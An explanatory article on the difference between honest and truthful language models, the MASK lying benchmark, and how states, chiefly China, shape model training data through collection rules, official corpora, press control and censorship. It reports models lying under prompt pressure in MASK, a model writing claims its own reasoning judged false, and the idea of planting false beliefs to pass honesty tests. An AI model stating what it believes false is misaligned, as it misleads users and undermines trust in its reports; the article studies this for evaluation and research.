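# Honesty and truthfulness in AI models when a state controls the training data

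## What is the difference between an honest model and a truthful one?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how writing continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and people ask them about history, law and public affairs much as they would consult an encyclopedia. Honesty and truthfulness are two standards for judging the answers. A model is honest if it states only what it believes, even when the belief is false, and truthful if it states only what is true, regardless of what it believes.

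For most questions the difference hardly matters, because a model that has learned from many independent sources will usually be right if it reports what it believes. The difference begins to matter when someone with a stake in the answer has chosen the sources. Suppose a government fills the available text with a false official account of an event. A model trained on that text may give users the same false answer for either of two reasons. It may repeat the official account while holding a better-founded belief, which is misreporting. Or it may believe the official account, in which case its answer is a sincere error and, by the definition just given, honest.

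### Two stages of training

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation a little more likely. Nobody marks the passages as true or false. The model learns both facts and popular errors because both help it predict the text. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which would repeat the common belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

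In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and rewarding it for the desired kind of answer. This determines its tone, what it refuses and how it handles awkward questions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model was first trained on a mixture of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data generated by other models. It then went through post-training intended to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits a published statement of values. Honesty training is a kind of post-training that rewards the model for reporting what it believes.

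Roughly speaking, a model gets most of its beliefs from pretraining and most of its habits in reporting them from post-training, though post-training can teach facts too. A false belief and a dishonest habit may therefore need different remedies.

### Honest, truthful, undeluded

Evans and colleagues separated three properties to work out what rules should govern the statements of AI systems. Each property links two of these things: what a system states, what it believes, and how the world is. In their notation, S stands for any statement, and the arrow means that whenever the left side holds, the right side does too.

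- Honest: for every S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S). The system states only what it believes.
- Truthful: for every S, states(S) ⇒ true(S). The system states only what is true.
- Undeluded: for every S, believes(S) ⇒ true(S). The system believes only what is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Because it is honest, it believes whatever it states, and because it is undeluded, whatever it believes is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, since an honest system that states even one false belief is untruthful.

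A truthful system is not necessarily honest either. It could hold false beliefs that it never voices, or state truths that it does not believe. Evans and colleagues nonetheless think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest. That seems right in practice, because a system that made only true statements while disbelieving some of them would need a way to get those statements right without relying on its beliefs.

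Truthfulness is, in practice, a matter of degree. No system that says much will always be right, so Evans and colleagues call a system "truthful" if it rarely states falsehoods. They reserve "honest" for complete honesty, which they think may be achievable. They also point out that a system that states and believes nothing passes all three tests. This matters a good deal for politically sensitive subjects, because a model that declines every question about a massacre has stated no falsehood and contradicted no belief. Evans and colleagues therefore describe a broader truthfulness, which requires a system to be informative and clear, to avoid misleading people with true statements, and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They set this broader standard aside as too vague to enforce, and "truthful" here has their narrow meaning.

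All of this assumes that a program can have beliefs. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to identify them, but they expect a good method to find beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. Here, a belief similarly means a claim that a model relies on across questions, tasks and challenges, rather than one it only repeats when asked.

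### One death toll, four cases

In an invented example, a dam fails above a provincial town and 400 people die. The government announces 40 deaths, and the country's newspapers and schoolbooks print that figure. Years later, a user asks a model how many people died.

| | The model reports its belief | The model contradicts its belief |
|---|---|---|
| It believes 400 died (true) | It answers 400. Honest and truthful. | It answers 40. Misreporting, and the answer is false. |
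| It believes 40 died (false) | It answers 40. A sincere error: honest, but not truthful. | It answers 400. Misreporting, and the answer is true. |

A model can answer 40 for two different reasons. It may have learned the correct figure but give 40 anyway, perhaps because post-training penalised it for contradicting the government. Training that rewards it for reporting what it believes could then bring out the correct figure. Or it may believe the figure of 40 from the schoolbooks, in which case rewarding sincerity would only reinforce that answer, because the model has no correct figure to report.

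The bottom right-hand cell looks like a logician's curiosity. A model believes 40, says 400, and so tells the user the truth dishonestly. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* mentions this possibility, and it is not hard to imagine how it might arise. An exile newspaper could run the model on its website with instructions to give the death toll as 400, and the model, which believes the official figure, could comply. Honesty training would make this model's answer worse, since it would replace a true figure with a false one. (Contradicting a false belief does not guarantee a true answer, of course. The model might have said 4. Only with a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than 100 people died, does the denial of a false belief always land on the truth.)

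Official figures are also often correct. If 40 people really had died, a model that believed the announcement and repeated it would be both honest and truthful, no matter how tightly the government controlled the news.

### Why lying depends on belief

Someone who reads a stopped clock and tells a friend the wrong time has made a mistake, but few people would call it a lie. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. Following the philosopher James Mahon, it defines lying as making a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B, with the intent that the receiver believe S. This definition excludes hallucinations, which are a model's confident inventions, unless they contradict what the model believes.

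On this account, a model that says 40 while believing 400 is lying if it intends to deceive, and so is one that says 400 while believing 40. A model that repeats what the schoolbooks say is not lying if it believes them.

Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" differently, as a false statement that has been strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. They chose this definition because they doubted that most systems of the time had beliefs, and because the harm to the listener is the same whether or not the speaker believes the falsehood. The definition might count some sincere errors as lies, if training favoured the falsehood because it benefited the system. A falsehood that benefits a government rather than the system does not fit the definition neatly. The word "misreporting" avoids the dispute because it covers any statement that contradicts the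 model's belief, whatever the motive.

The choice of definition determines what an inspector has to check. An inspector tests for truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the world, and for honesty by comparing them with the system's beliefs, so a system that states a falsehood it believes can still pass the honesty test. Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating a particular falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer could also plant the belief on purpose and deploy the system where its error would mislead users most. A government that shapes the text others train on could cause the same result, perhaps without the developer noticing.

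This was one of their reasons for preferring a standard of truthfulness. Their standard forbids only "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The judgement takes into account what information the system had. If other sources misled the system, Evans and colleagues think the falsehood was probably not negligent and that no sanction is appropriate. So a model that learned the false death toll from a uniform national press might be excused under their truthfulness standard as well as under a standard of honesty. But they hold developers responsible for systems that do not robustly aim at the truth, so a developer might be faulted for choosing sources carelessly. They propose dedicated institutions to make these rulings.

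### Older and wider vocabularies

The underlying distinction is older than language models. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams described two virtues, which he called Sincerity and Accuracy. Sincere people say what they actually believe, while accurate people take care to acquire true beliefs by checking, resisting wishful thinking and continuing to look after they have found a convenient answer. Sincerity corresponds closely to honesty in a model. But Williams used "truthfulness" for both virtues together, so the word means something different in his book than in the AI literature.

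Accuracy in his sense also differs from having true beliefs. A careful historian deceived by forged archives may have shown the virtue and still be wrong. It is less clear where the virtue could lie in a model's case, because the model does not choose or check its sources during pretraining. That work is left to whoever assembles the training data.

AI researchers use "honesty" in a narrow sense and a wider one. In the narrow sense, a model is honest if its statements match its beliefs. In the wider sense, it must also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, and it must admit when it does not know something. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang et al., 2023), for example, treats admitting ignorance as central. Anthropic includes calibration and non-deception in honesty and uses "truthfulness" to mean asserting only what one believes, according to *Honesty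 & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. This definition of truthfulness is almost identical to Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty.

The narrow sense of honesty is more useful for studying state influence because it keeps insincerity separate from factual error. There is a good argument for the wider sense, which includes calibration, because a model that guesses in a confident tone misrepresents how sure it is, even if no single sentence contradicts a belief. But nobody can measure calibration without knowing which claims are true. A model that learned the false figure of 40 from a thousand agreeing documents would probably be very sure of it, and so badly calibrated, without being insincere.

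### The MASK benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Many of the older benchmarks that developers cited as evidence of honesty measured knowledge. Models scored well by giving correct answers, so a better-informed model looked more honest. Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, designed MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to separate honesty from knowledge. They keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private so that they can detect models that have merely adapted to the public ones.

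Each example uses a proposition whose correct value the researchers know, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers then test the model in two kinds of conversation. In the first, a human-written prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It may cast the model as a company's press officer, ask it to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or invite it to make up a statistic. In the second, the researchers ask the model the question three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions to check whether its answers are consistent. If the answers vary or conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief on the point.

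A second language model, acting as judge, reads the replies and extracts the value that each one asserts. A simple program then compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answer and counts a mismatch as a lie. It also compares the neutral answer with the correct value to measure accuracy. Evasive replies are a separate category. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples on which the model did not lie.

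The honesty score doesn't depend on the correct value. If a model gave the death toll as 40 both when asked neutrally and under pressure, MASK would record it as honest but inaccurate. If it believed 40 but said 400 under pressure, MASK would record a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models and found that most would lie readily. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Their main finding was that, across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%).

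Part of that fall may come from how the score works. A small model with no stable belief about a topic cannot contradict itself, so MASK counts it as not lying. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B lied on only 13.1% of examples, for an honesty score of nearly 87%, yet it gave an openly honest answer on just 13.9%. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases without a belief, the correlation between scale and honesty weakened but stayed negative. On a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies even once in ten attempts, the same correction left no correlation. It is therefore safer to conclude that scale does not make models honest than that it makes them dishonest.

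Two checks support MASK's verdicts. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. When the researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. The model could often identify its own false statement once it was no longer under pressure, as one would expect if it had been misreporting rather than ignorant.

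The scores of early 2025 are out of date. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, the top honesty scores are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, when allowed to reason before answering, reached 95.3%, against 53.0% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model of the same period. Models still differed widely in 2026, when Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gave about 45% for Meta's own model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The blogger who reran MASK on seven newer models found that most still sat on or below the old downward trend, but two were far more honest than the trend predicted and also among the most accurate. Evidently, capability and honesty can go together when developers train for both. Ren and colleagues had already suspected that design choices and later training explained the better scores.

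The gains also do not always last. Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4%, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. This misreporting was unusually easy to observe, because the model's written reasoning identified the claim as false and the request as low in harm before the model complied.

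MASK has gaps, some of them on topics that interest governments. It tests for false statements but not omissions, and its designers excluded questions whose answers are subjective or widely disputed. It also scores only one proposition per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a case about rodents in a church in which the model did not lie about the proposition being tested but invented reassuring details around it, and MASK's procedure counted the reply as non-deceptive. The paper considers this less troubling when the aim is to compare models, since the differences between them will probably still show.

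For state-controlled training data, the most important limitation of MASK is that it treats a model's consistent answer to a neutral question as its belief. That is reasonable if the pressure comes only from the prompt. But post-training could teach a model to answer 40 in every setting, even though it still stores the correct figure, 400. The model would answer 40 to the neutral question, its answers to related questions might well agree, and it would score as honest, exactly like a model that had never encountered any other number. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the model uses the same figure in other tasks, challenge its answer, and look for traces of the correct figure inside the model.

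## How can a state control what a model learns from?

Whether a model stores the true death toll depends first on whether the text it learned from contained that figure. Governments can influence this text in four main ways. They can restrict what developers may collect, supply developers with official collections of text, control what newspapers and websites publish online, and censor material so that it is missing from the web. Controlling the press and censoring the web require no contact with AI developers, so they can affect models built in other countries.

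Most of the evidence comes from China, whose government has published detailed rules on training data. Other governments have similar interests. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build models that follow the government's line, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

### Rules on what developers may collect

On 25 April 2025 China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its Standardization Administration issued two national standards, which took effect on 1 November. One covers generative AI services in general. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The other, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial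 intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers training text in more detail. Developers helped to write both, and Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the services standard.

The central rule is that no more than 5% of any one source, such as a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, may be "illegal and unhealthy information". Before collecting from a source, the developer assesses a random sample of it by hand, with keywords or with a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). If more than 5% of the content falls into the forbidden category, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples again and must not train on any source that exceeds the limit.

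The limit applies to whole sources. Suppose an overseas Chinese-language newspaper has 10,000 articles online, and the sample suggests that 6% of them are illegal or unhealthy. The developer then can't use any of the site, including about 9,400 acceptable articles on subjects such as football and property prices. If the figure is 4%, the newspaper passes the test, but the developer must still remove the forbidden articles, because both standards also require developers to filter all training data before using it.

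The forbidden category covers 29 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other 21 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of individual rights such as privacy. A site could therefore fail because it hosts pirated novels, so the share of "illegal and unhealthy" material in a source does not measure political dissent.

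Developers anywhere would recognize much of this list. The political items are vaguer, and the one on the national image makes no exception for true statements. A reviewer could therefore classify an accurate report of 400 deaths as forbidden while allowing the official figure of 40. The companion standard requires developers to assess whether their data are genuine or true (the Chinese word, 真实性, covers both), but it gives no method. An assessor checks the design documents, logs and equipment only to see whether the developer did this.

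The services standard recommends a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, updated weekly, with at least 200 terms for each of the eight core-values risks. In its final test of the filtered data, reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of forbidden content. Automatic tools also check at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. At that mark, a corpus (a collection of training text) of a billion documents could pass with 20 million that contain forbidden content, and keyword tools would also miss anything written in euphemisms.

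Both standards require a developer that uses foreign data to combine it with domestic Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, but neither gives a number. CSET's translators point out that "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Under the companion standard, the data must be mixed within the same batch of training, presumably so that developers cannot train on foreign text alone for long stretches. A developer that uses only domestic data does not have to add any foreign data.

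Developers must also draw each type of data from several sources, and the companion standard requires every source to make up at least 1% of its type. Taken literally, this rule would allow at most 100 sources for Chinese text. That seems incompatible with collecting web text from thousands of domains, so assessors probably either interpret "source" broadly or do not enforce the minimum. The drafters tightened the companion standard late in the process. A March 2024 draft, which CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), had neither the 5% limit nor the mixing rule.

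### Enforcement, and what the rules leave unknown

Both standards carry the prefix GB/T, which marks a national standard as recommended rather than compulsory. A catalogue entry for a sister standard of the same date, the *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), lists that standard as recommended. CSET's translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. Even so, a company that wants to register a chatbot has good reason to follow the services standard, which is meant to support the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

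Assessors applying the standards rely heavily on the developer's own paperwork. To check the 5% limit, an assessor reads a tenth of the developer's records of source checks and looks at how the developer handled the sources that failed.

The regulator's own checks reportedly examine a model's answers. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 account that the Cyberspace Administration of China requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. (The 2025 standard sets much lower minimums of 2,000 questions and 500 prompts.) A developer could pass such tests through post-training alone, whatever its corpus contained.

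There is some direct evidence that companies filter their training text. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article that described Chinese companies removing "problematic" information as the first step in building a model. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model, as quoted in Lingua Sinica's newsletter *China Chatbot 15*, states that the company filtered out "contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures". DeepSeek presented this as a way to reduce bias, while *China Chatbot 15* treats it as an example of Party bias entering models under the name of "debiasing". The quoted words fit either reading because they do not identify the topics removed.

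China's rules on collecting training data are well documented, and so is filtering by developers. Any claim that a particular event is missing from a particular model's corpus is an inference, and sometimes a wrong one. *Financial Times* journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Its training must have left it able to produce such criticism.

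### Official corpora

The services standard limits how often a model may refuse to answer. The model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content. To check this, developers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Deleting text cannot give a model acceptable answers to such questions, so developers also need text that answers them in an approved way.

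Officials and scholars close to the Chinese state have argued for supplying models with politically acceptable text. Li (2024), who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* ("Thoughts on building a Chinese AI corpus with Chinese characteristics for the new era") that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on its training corpus. Li wanted the government to make corpus-building a national strategy and keep the content in the correct political direction. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for services that imitate human companions that would go further than requiring providers to remove forbidden text. GMT8 Press' *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025) reported that, under the draft, providers would have to use datasets that conform to core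 socialist values.

The best-documented official collection is the "mainstream values corpus" of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In January 2026, People's Daily (2026) printed speeches by two managers of the website that built the corpus, who said it held more than 32 million basic documents, 5 million image-text pairs and 320,000 question-answer pairs. The material comes from Party newspapers and websites and from important Party and state documents. The questions target subjects on which language models are weak. Staff write the answers by hand, then put them through the three reviews and three proofreadings customary in Chinese publishing.

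According to the same speeches, the corpus is "connected" to more than ten leading models and has a corrective effect on them, and the website plans to open part of it to the public. The National Data Administration has selected it as an exemplary high-quality dataset. By June an alliance had formed around it, the newspaper reported in *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* (2026) ("Promote deeper media integration, improve the guidance of public opinion"). The alliance includes China Telecom's cloud business, the speech-technology company iFlytek, the academic database CNKI and Peking University. A newspaper subsidiary and the software group Kingsoft launched a corpus-based product for drafting official documents.

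Nearly all of this comes from the producer, which has an interest in making the corpus sound important. The newspaper names none of the ten models and gives no measurement of the corrective effect. "Connected" is also ambiguous. Developers could use the documents in pretraining, use the question-and-answer pairs in post-training, which suits their format, or let a finished model search the corpus while answering. These uses would affect a model's beliefs very differently. In a large pretraining corpus of web pages, 32 million documents might have only a modest influence, whereas 320,000 carefully written answers would be a large set for post-training.

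Not every official corpus is political. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and nearly 100 research institutions presented the Aocang corpus, a national repository of scientific data for training AI, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). A model trained on it might well become more accurate.

The Chinese state also cannot yet supply as much text as it wants to. The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows* describes Chinese data as fragmented and locked up in separate departments and companies. Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放* ("Building, sharing and opening public AI corpora"), studied local governments and found that public corpora were still at an exploratory stage. Officials often did not understand what was wanted, had little incentive or ability to provide it, and worried about being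 blamed if something went wrong.

### Control of the press that fills the web

A government that directs its newspapers influences training text even if it doesn't have AI in mind. It scripts a story, hundreds of outlets publish it, and the programs that gather web text for pretraining collect the copies. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report from six studies that government control of the media already affects what models say in this way.

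The usual cleaning of web text would do little to stop a state from controlling what a model learns from. Ball and Hackemann describe the common filters, which remove duplicates, personal information, adult material and badly written or boilerplate pages. Official news is competently edited, so it would pass most of them. Removing duplicates should reduce the weight of a story that many papers reprint word for word, but versions with small changes can survive.

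Ball and Hackemann argue that this explains why Western models have censored themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. This is plausible, but the behaviour alone does not prove it, since the developers' post-training could also differ between languages. Researchers can search open collections of web text for state media, but they cannot search the training data of commercial models because, as the project page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* notes, the developers do not disclose their corpora. Researchers can only infer that those corpora contain state media, although the inference is fairly safe if the developer used the open web.

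### Censorship and the gaps it leaves

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, showed early on that censorship can affect language technology through its training data. They compared Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, the domestic alternative. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since May 2015, after years of intermittent blocks. Earlier research on a block in 2005 found that even contributors outside the mainland wrote less once they lost their mainland readers. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia.

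Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, and its editors must register under their real names. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders and the military, they may cite only government media. The site has no entry on some subjects, including the Tiananmen crackdown of 4 June 1989 and the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth movement, the site automatically returned an error.

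Yang and Roberts then examined word embeddings from each encyclopedia. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300, that act as coordinates. A program sets these numbers by going through the text and moving words that appear in similar contexts closer together. Another team had already made the embeddings from the two encyclopedias with the same program, so the differences between them come from the text. Yang and Roberts also used a third set, made from the *People's Daily* of 1947 to 2016.

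To see how favourably an embedding places a word *t*, such as "democracy", they compared it with a list *A* of positive words and a list *B* of negative ones:

s(t, A, B) = [average of cos(t, p) over all p in A] − [average of cos(t, q) over all q in B]

Cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, which is higher when the vectors point in similar directions. A high score means the word is associated with more favorable words. They averaged the scores over a group of related words for each topic, subtracted the Wikipedia average from the Baidu Baike average, and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

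They did this with two pairs of word lists. One pair followed themes of Chinese propaganda and contrasted words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of positive and negative words. In the table, a negative number means Baidu Baike places the topic less favourably than Wikipedia does, and an asterisk marks a *p*-value of 0.05 or less.

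| Topic | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| Figures the Party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Figures the Party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |
| The Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* |

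Most of the results went in the direction Yang and Roberts had predicted, and comparing Wikipedia with the *People's Daily* gave similar results. The exception was the denounced figures, mostly activists and dissidents, whom Baidu Baike places, if anything, more favourably than Wikipedia does on the general word list. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people for their names to form strong associations. Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller, yet it has more pages linking to 12 of the 18 figures. The lack of text seems mostly to have left the names without a clear meaning in the embedding, rather than with a negative one.

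Yang and Roberts then tested whether any of this mattered in use. They labelled about 5,000 ordinary Chinese news headlines by sentiment and used them to train programs to tell positive headlines from negative ones. The programs differed only in their embeddings. They tested the programs on roughly 12,600 headlines about the political topics.

Overall accuracy barely changed. The best type of program reached 82.8% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so someone who looked only at accuracy would probably have chosen Baidu Baike. But the programs that used Baidu Baike made different mistakes. They judged headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively, and headlines about figures the Party praises more positively. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A program that used Baidu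 Baike labelled it negative, while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human readers found it positive. Headlines about the Party, surveillance, social control and historical events mostly showed no clear difference. The effects on the democratic topics were also smaller in the most accurate type of program.

Yang and Roberts admit they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in who writes for them and what those people know, and censorship influences both. Embeddings are much simpler than today's language models. They record which words go together and cannot state or believe anything, so the study is evidence of an inherited slant rather than a false belief.

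A model's beliefs depend a lot on what text remains after censorship. If censors had removed every report of the dam failure, a model would have no death toll to learn, and an honest model should say it does not know. If they had removed only the reports of 400 deaths, the remaining reports would all give a toll of 40. Baidu Baike's rule on sources has this second effect on sensitive pages, because it excludes independent reports and allows official ones.

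### Control of pretraining compared with control of post-training

A state that wants a model to give the official answer can leave pretraining unchanged and have the developer either change the model afterwards or block unwanted answers as they appear. Ball and Hackemann compare these options, and the table follows their ratings.

| | Filtering of pretraining text | Post-training | Control while the model answers |
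|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining process | The model's internal numbers | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These ratings are Ball and Hackemann's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons behind them are clear enough. Changing the pretraining text changes what the model knows, but the developer has to train the model again from the start, which only well-funded organisations can afford. Ball and Hackemann argue that a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user supplies it, though this may be too strong where a model can work out a missing fact from others that remain. Post-training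 costs less and changes how the model responds, but further training can undo it and users can sometimes get around it with clever prompts. Hidden instructions and output filters are cheaper still, and the developer can change them in minutes, but they don't change what the model knows.

A censor who needs to act quickly can use an output filter. It can block the name of a minister who falls from favour the same day, while a new pretraining run may be months away. Filtering the pretraining text makes more sense for settled matters, such as the official history of an event decades ago. False answers caused by post-training tend to be misreporting, while those caused by filtering the pretraining text tend to be sincere errors.

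The table describes the costs for someone who works on the model directly. A government that already controls its press and censors its web faces quite different costs. It may influence pretraining at almost no extra cost, because it needs no access to anyone's pretraining process and the developer pays for the computing. But this gives it less precise control. It cannot decide which pages a foreign developer will collect or how heavily the developer will weight them, and it cannot recall the copies of censored articles that others have already saved abroad.

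## What does state media in training data do to a model's answers?

State-scripted news could reach foreign training data without changing what the models tell people. In six studies, five of them on China, Waight and colleagues tested both whether the news gets into the data and whether it changes the models' answers. They accept that each study alone has other possible explanations, but argue that the influence of state media best explains all six.

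The researchers studied state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or curates, wherever it appears. They used two collections. One holds 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, both Party and commercial, printed between 2012 and 2022 on instructions from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

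### State text in the training data

In the first study, they compared these articles with nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted two documents as a match if enough of their five-word sequences were the same. To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs just above the threshold, one judged that 85.6% involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

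About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia's own site, though the comparison is uneven because it counts Wikipedia by web address and state media by wording. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, state-coordinated text still appeared 12 times as often. Among documents that named Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name, while documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

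Most of the matching documents mix passages of official text with other material rather than simply reprinting it. Only 12% come from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

Researchers can't search the training text of commercial models in the same way, so the second study looked for traces of state media in the models themselves. Language models memorise some of the phrases that appear often in their training data. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 distinctive of other Chinese web text. They gave the first half of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.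 The state phrases were also harder to predict, so the models probably didn't complete them just because they were clichés.

This is good evidence that the models had seen the text. But a model can recite a slogan without its answers to other questions changing, and only an experiment could show whether those answers change.

### Retraining a model on scripted news

Ideally, researchers would train a large commercial model twice, with and without state media, and compare the results, but nobody outside the companies can do this, and it would be extremely expensive. For their third study, Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. It suited the test because Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so its training data probably included almost no Chinese state media.

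The researchers trained one copy of the model on scripted news. They trained a second on unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated text. They then gave every copy and the original model the same brief post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

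The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese. For each question, GPT-4o chose whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. An unchanged copy's answer would be chosen about half the time. After only 6,400 training examples, the answers from the copy trained on scripted news were chosen almost 80% of the time. The other two copies also became more favourable to China, but less so.

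Those two copies make the result easier to interpret. Any Chinese text might make a mostly English model answer more favorably about China, since people writing in Chinese may well think better of the country than people writing in English. The copy trained on web pages shows how large that effect is. News about officials and Party meetings might also be flattering no matter who writes it, and the copy trained on unscripted news helps account for that. The scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted articles on similar topics from the same years, so the scripting itself seems to matter.

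The matching is rough, though, because the topic categories are as broad as "local politics" and two matched articles may describe quite different events. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap between the two news copies measures only what scripting adds. The full effect of controlling the press could be larger.

The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how much retraining can change a model's responses. Each copy had been retrained on 64,000 examples by that point.

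| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds the power. |
| Chinese web pages | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. |
| Unscripted news | No. China is a socialist state with a hybrid system. |
| Scripted news | No. China is a democratic country, and its system reflects "people's democracy". |

"People's democracy" is the Party's own term, and the model repeated it along with the conclusion. Not every question produced such a clear order. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China were fair, the copy trained on web pages answered that they were and that China had a multi-party system with free voting. The copy trained on unscripted news mentioned problems, such as the need for candidates to get government approval. Llama 2 13B is a weak model with little Chinese, and its individual answers are noisy, so the average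 over 144 questions is much better evidence than any one answer.

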